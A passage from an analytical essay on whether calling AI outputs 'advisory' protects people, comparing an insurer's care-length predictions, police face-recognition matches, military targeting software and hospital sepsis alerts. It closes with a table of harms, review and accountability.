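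In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the public health coverage that older Americans are entitled to. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the families' allegation that the program was used to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements.

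UnitedHealth's side responds that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the group that includes naviHealth, called it "a guide" for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. The spokesperson told Becker's, which later published *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

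The main public evidence of the algorithm's influence comes from the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the number of days the algorithm projected, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the goal applied to each patient, employees could hardly have met it while using their own judgment. A goal for the average across many patients would have left them more room, since longer stays could offset shorter ones.

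A prediction with a target attached starts to become an instruction, if the test is what happens to someone who disagrees with it. Staff can depart from the prediction in any single case, but they miss the target if they do so often.

To test whether the predictions affected how long it paid for patients' care, UnitedHealth would have to hide them for a random group of patients and compare that group with the rest. As in dispatch, a close match between the predictions and the actual stays wouldn't be enough to show an effect.

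No court has decided whether the allegation is true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with it (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting at least part of the request in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the amount that members overpaid for their insurance.

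The label clearly matters here. If UnitedHealth used the tool as it does now but called its output a decision, it would concede much of what the families are trying to prove, and members might get money back. Patients would also know what to challenge. At present, a patient who appeals the end of her coverage argues about her medical condition and may never learn that a prediction played a part. Even if she wins, she may already have gone home too early or paid for the extra days herself.

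### Face matches as investigative leads

Police face recognition seems to have an unusually good advisory label. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of faces and returns a list of people who look similar. Many police forces call each match an *investigative lead*. The Orlando police policy, quoted in Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*, adds that a match is neither a positive identification nor *probable cause*, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. Officers have to make their own identification.

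Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. Face recognition returned Robert Dillon as a 93 percent match, and police arrested him in August 2024 at his home some 300 miles away, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. His lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the software had only put him on a list of possible matches. They claim that the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification, left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application and skipped routine steps that would have cleared him. No court has yet tested these claims.

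The 93 percent figure may have made matters worse. It is the software's measure of how similar two pictures are, not the chance that Dillon was the man. In a database of several million faces, a number of strangers could look that similar to a grainy picture of someone else.

An officer who wants to check a match often shows a witness a set of photographs. The witness's choice is not independent evidence, because the software has already picked the person in the database who most resembles the suspect, and that person will naturally stand out next to five ordinary photographs. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. An officer can therefore obey the Orlando wording, get a witness's identification, and still be relying on the software. In a Florida case that Right on Crime describes,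 police put an old photograph of a man named Burgess in a line-up after a face search, and a hotel employee picked him out. The prosecutor later dropped the case.

The label can also get lost when people pass information on. Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, spent months in jail over crimes in Maryland, a state she had never visited. In a letter on her behalf, the ACLU (2026) writes that a detective acted on a tip from a company's investigator, and that any real follow-up would have revealed that the tip came from face recognition. If so, the detective didn't know the tip was a face recognition match and couldn't have treated it with suitable caution.

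Courts and prosecutors provide a later check, but it can be slow. Christopher Gatlin spent more than 16 months in a Missouri jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. The check came sooner for Alvi Choudhury in Britain. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), his solicitor recounts that the officers who came to interview him quickly agreed he wasn't the man in the picture. The police could have seen that before the arrest if they had compared the faces properly.

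These cases prove that the label can fail, but they don't show how often. Wrongful arrests come to light because somebody sues, while nobody publishes the number of searches that led officers to the right person or to someone they sensibly ruled out.

Some police forces have responded to misidentifications by reminding officers that face recognition is only advisory, and others have changed their rules. After his officers wrongly had a man named Reid arrested, a deputy chief in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, reminded commanders that face recognition was for generating leads and that an arrest needed other evidence. The sheriff's office later paid $200,000 without admitting fault (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*). Detroit adopted stricter rules as part of a settlement in 2024, after three misidentifications. Its searches have fallen 91 percent since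 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), a summary written by AI software. Fewer searches should mean fewer wrong matches, though the figure doesn't show whether officers check the remaining matches more carefully.

Removing the words "investigative lead" wouldn't make an arrest on a match alone lawful, because police would still need probable cause. Some officers might take matches even more seriously than they do now. Someone in Dillon's position would be most likely to lose out, because the label gives him an argument in court. A police force will find it awkward to defend an arrest based on a match alone after stating in writing that a match is no basis for one. UnitedHealth's label, by contrast, mainly helps the company.

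### Military targets

The stakes are highest when software recommends what to bomb. American forces have used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes the system's main uses as generating targets and related work, such as estimating the damage a strike will do. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the system incorporates Claude, Anthropic's language model.

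Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the American forces, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, as reported in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Forecast International also states that people select all the targets, in line with Defense Department policy.

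Both of Cooper's statements can be true. Software might search satellite pictures in seconds while officers still spend an hour on each target it finds. Or the officers' review might be part of what now takes seconds, leaving them too little time to catch a mistake. His assurance about final decisions is consistent with either case.

The pace of the war makes the question urgent. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites the American military's count of more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April, including 1,000 on the first day. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long each review took, because many officers work at once and planners may have chosen some targets months before. No one outside the military knows how many of the 13,000 targets came from software.

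Such systems can make basic errors. According to Tech Brew, American military tests in 2024 found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and an error might mean mistaking a truck for a tree. The system has probably improved since. Tech Brew also cites a former Israeli chief of staff, who said that one system used in Gaza could produce about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. If the number of reviewers doesn't grow nearly as fast, each target will get less attention.

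The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warning that people "may rely too much on the system" and not double-check it. Research on automation bias makes this plausible, but it is a prediction about officers who choose targets, not an observation of them. There is no public equivalent of the Swedish trial for these officers.

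The best-known possible error is the bombing of a school in Iran. The school had been on an American target list, according to a Washington Post report cited by Chatham House. The United States said it was investigating, and Democratic senators asked whether AI had helped to select the school. As of March, nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. An old map or a careless analyst could also put a school on a target list, so it would be wrong to count this as an AI failure. But the case shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out whether AI was involved.

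If the American military stopped claiming that people make the final decisions and changed nothing else, it would appear to be abandoning its own policy, and Congress would have good reason to intervene. Almost nothing would change for people in Iran, whose lives may depend on the system's output, because the advisory label gives them no remedy. They can't appeal before a strike, they seldom learn how anyone chose the target, and few courts would hear their claims afterwards.

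### A nurse who refused

Sometimes the advisory label is accurate. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to give the patient intravenous fluids quickly, which is part of the usual response to sepsis.

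When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys weren't working properly and a large amount of fluid might end up in her lungs. He said so, but the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

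The magazine relies on Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. A hospital spokesperson wouldn't discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" staff judgment. That was true of Hart and the doctor, but less true of the charge nurse, who treated the alert and the protocol together as an order.

Hart could see the catheter, knew what it meant and had enough time to object. The doctor had the authority to change the treatment and happened to be close enough to hear him, which the hospital had done little to ensure. If the doctor had been in another room, Hart would have been a nurse disobeying his supervisor over a patient with suspected sepsis, and the hospital's statement about supporting staff might not have protected him.

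Another nurse, Melissa Beebe, had less freedom to reject an alert. She works with cancer patients in Sacramento, California, and was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the software hadn't taken her patient's leukaemia into account. Under the hospital's rules, she needed a doctor's approval to override it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. A second opinion may be a reasonable precaution with sepsis, since delay can kill. But the doctor then makes the final decision, so the hospital should make sure that one is always available.

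A hospital can also reject an advisory tool that gives bad advice. Beebe told Scientific American that a wearable sensor on her unit kept producing vague alerts, and that nurses noticed the sickest patients sooner without it. After testing the sensor alongside its existing monitors for about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. This protects patients better than one nurse's refusal, because it removes the source of bad advice for every patient.

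### The cases compared

In the table, Seattle's diversion prompt is closer to a face match than to the sepsis alert, even though the prompt and the alert are both medical tools. The dispatcher can hear the caller but can't see her, and no colleague is likely to overhear a bad decision and correct it. If the Seattle Fire Department stopped saying that dispatchers have the final authority, a caller with a burst artery would be in just as much danger, but the department would need another answer when the city council asked why it had started using the prompts before anyone outside had evaluated them.

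| Case | Worst likely harm | Influence | Review | Later check | Scale of a repeated error | Do those affected know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested word in an email | A clumsy sentence | Perhaps high | Easy | The writer can correct it | Millions of users | Yes |
| Health chatbot | Death | Not reliably measured | The user has time but lacks skill | Only if she sees a clinician | Potentially millions of users | Yes |
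| nH Predict | Loss of needed care | Disputed | Disputed, with a reported 1% target | Appeal, perhaps too late | Many patients of one insurer | Often unclear |
| Face match | Months in jail | Decisive in some known cases | Often a line-up that the match has biased | Courts, sometimes after months | Every force using the same software | Often not |
| Sepsis alert (Henderson) | Death | High for one nurse, none for the other | Good, at the bedside | A doctor nearby | Every patient with a similar condition | Probably not |
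| Diversion prompt (Seattle) | Death | Not published | By ear, during the call | A nurse, but no tracking afterwards | Every 911 medical call in the city | No |
| Military target | Many deaths | Not public | Not public | None before the strike | Potentially thousands of targets | No |
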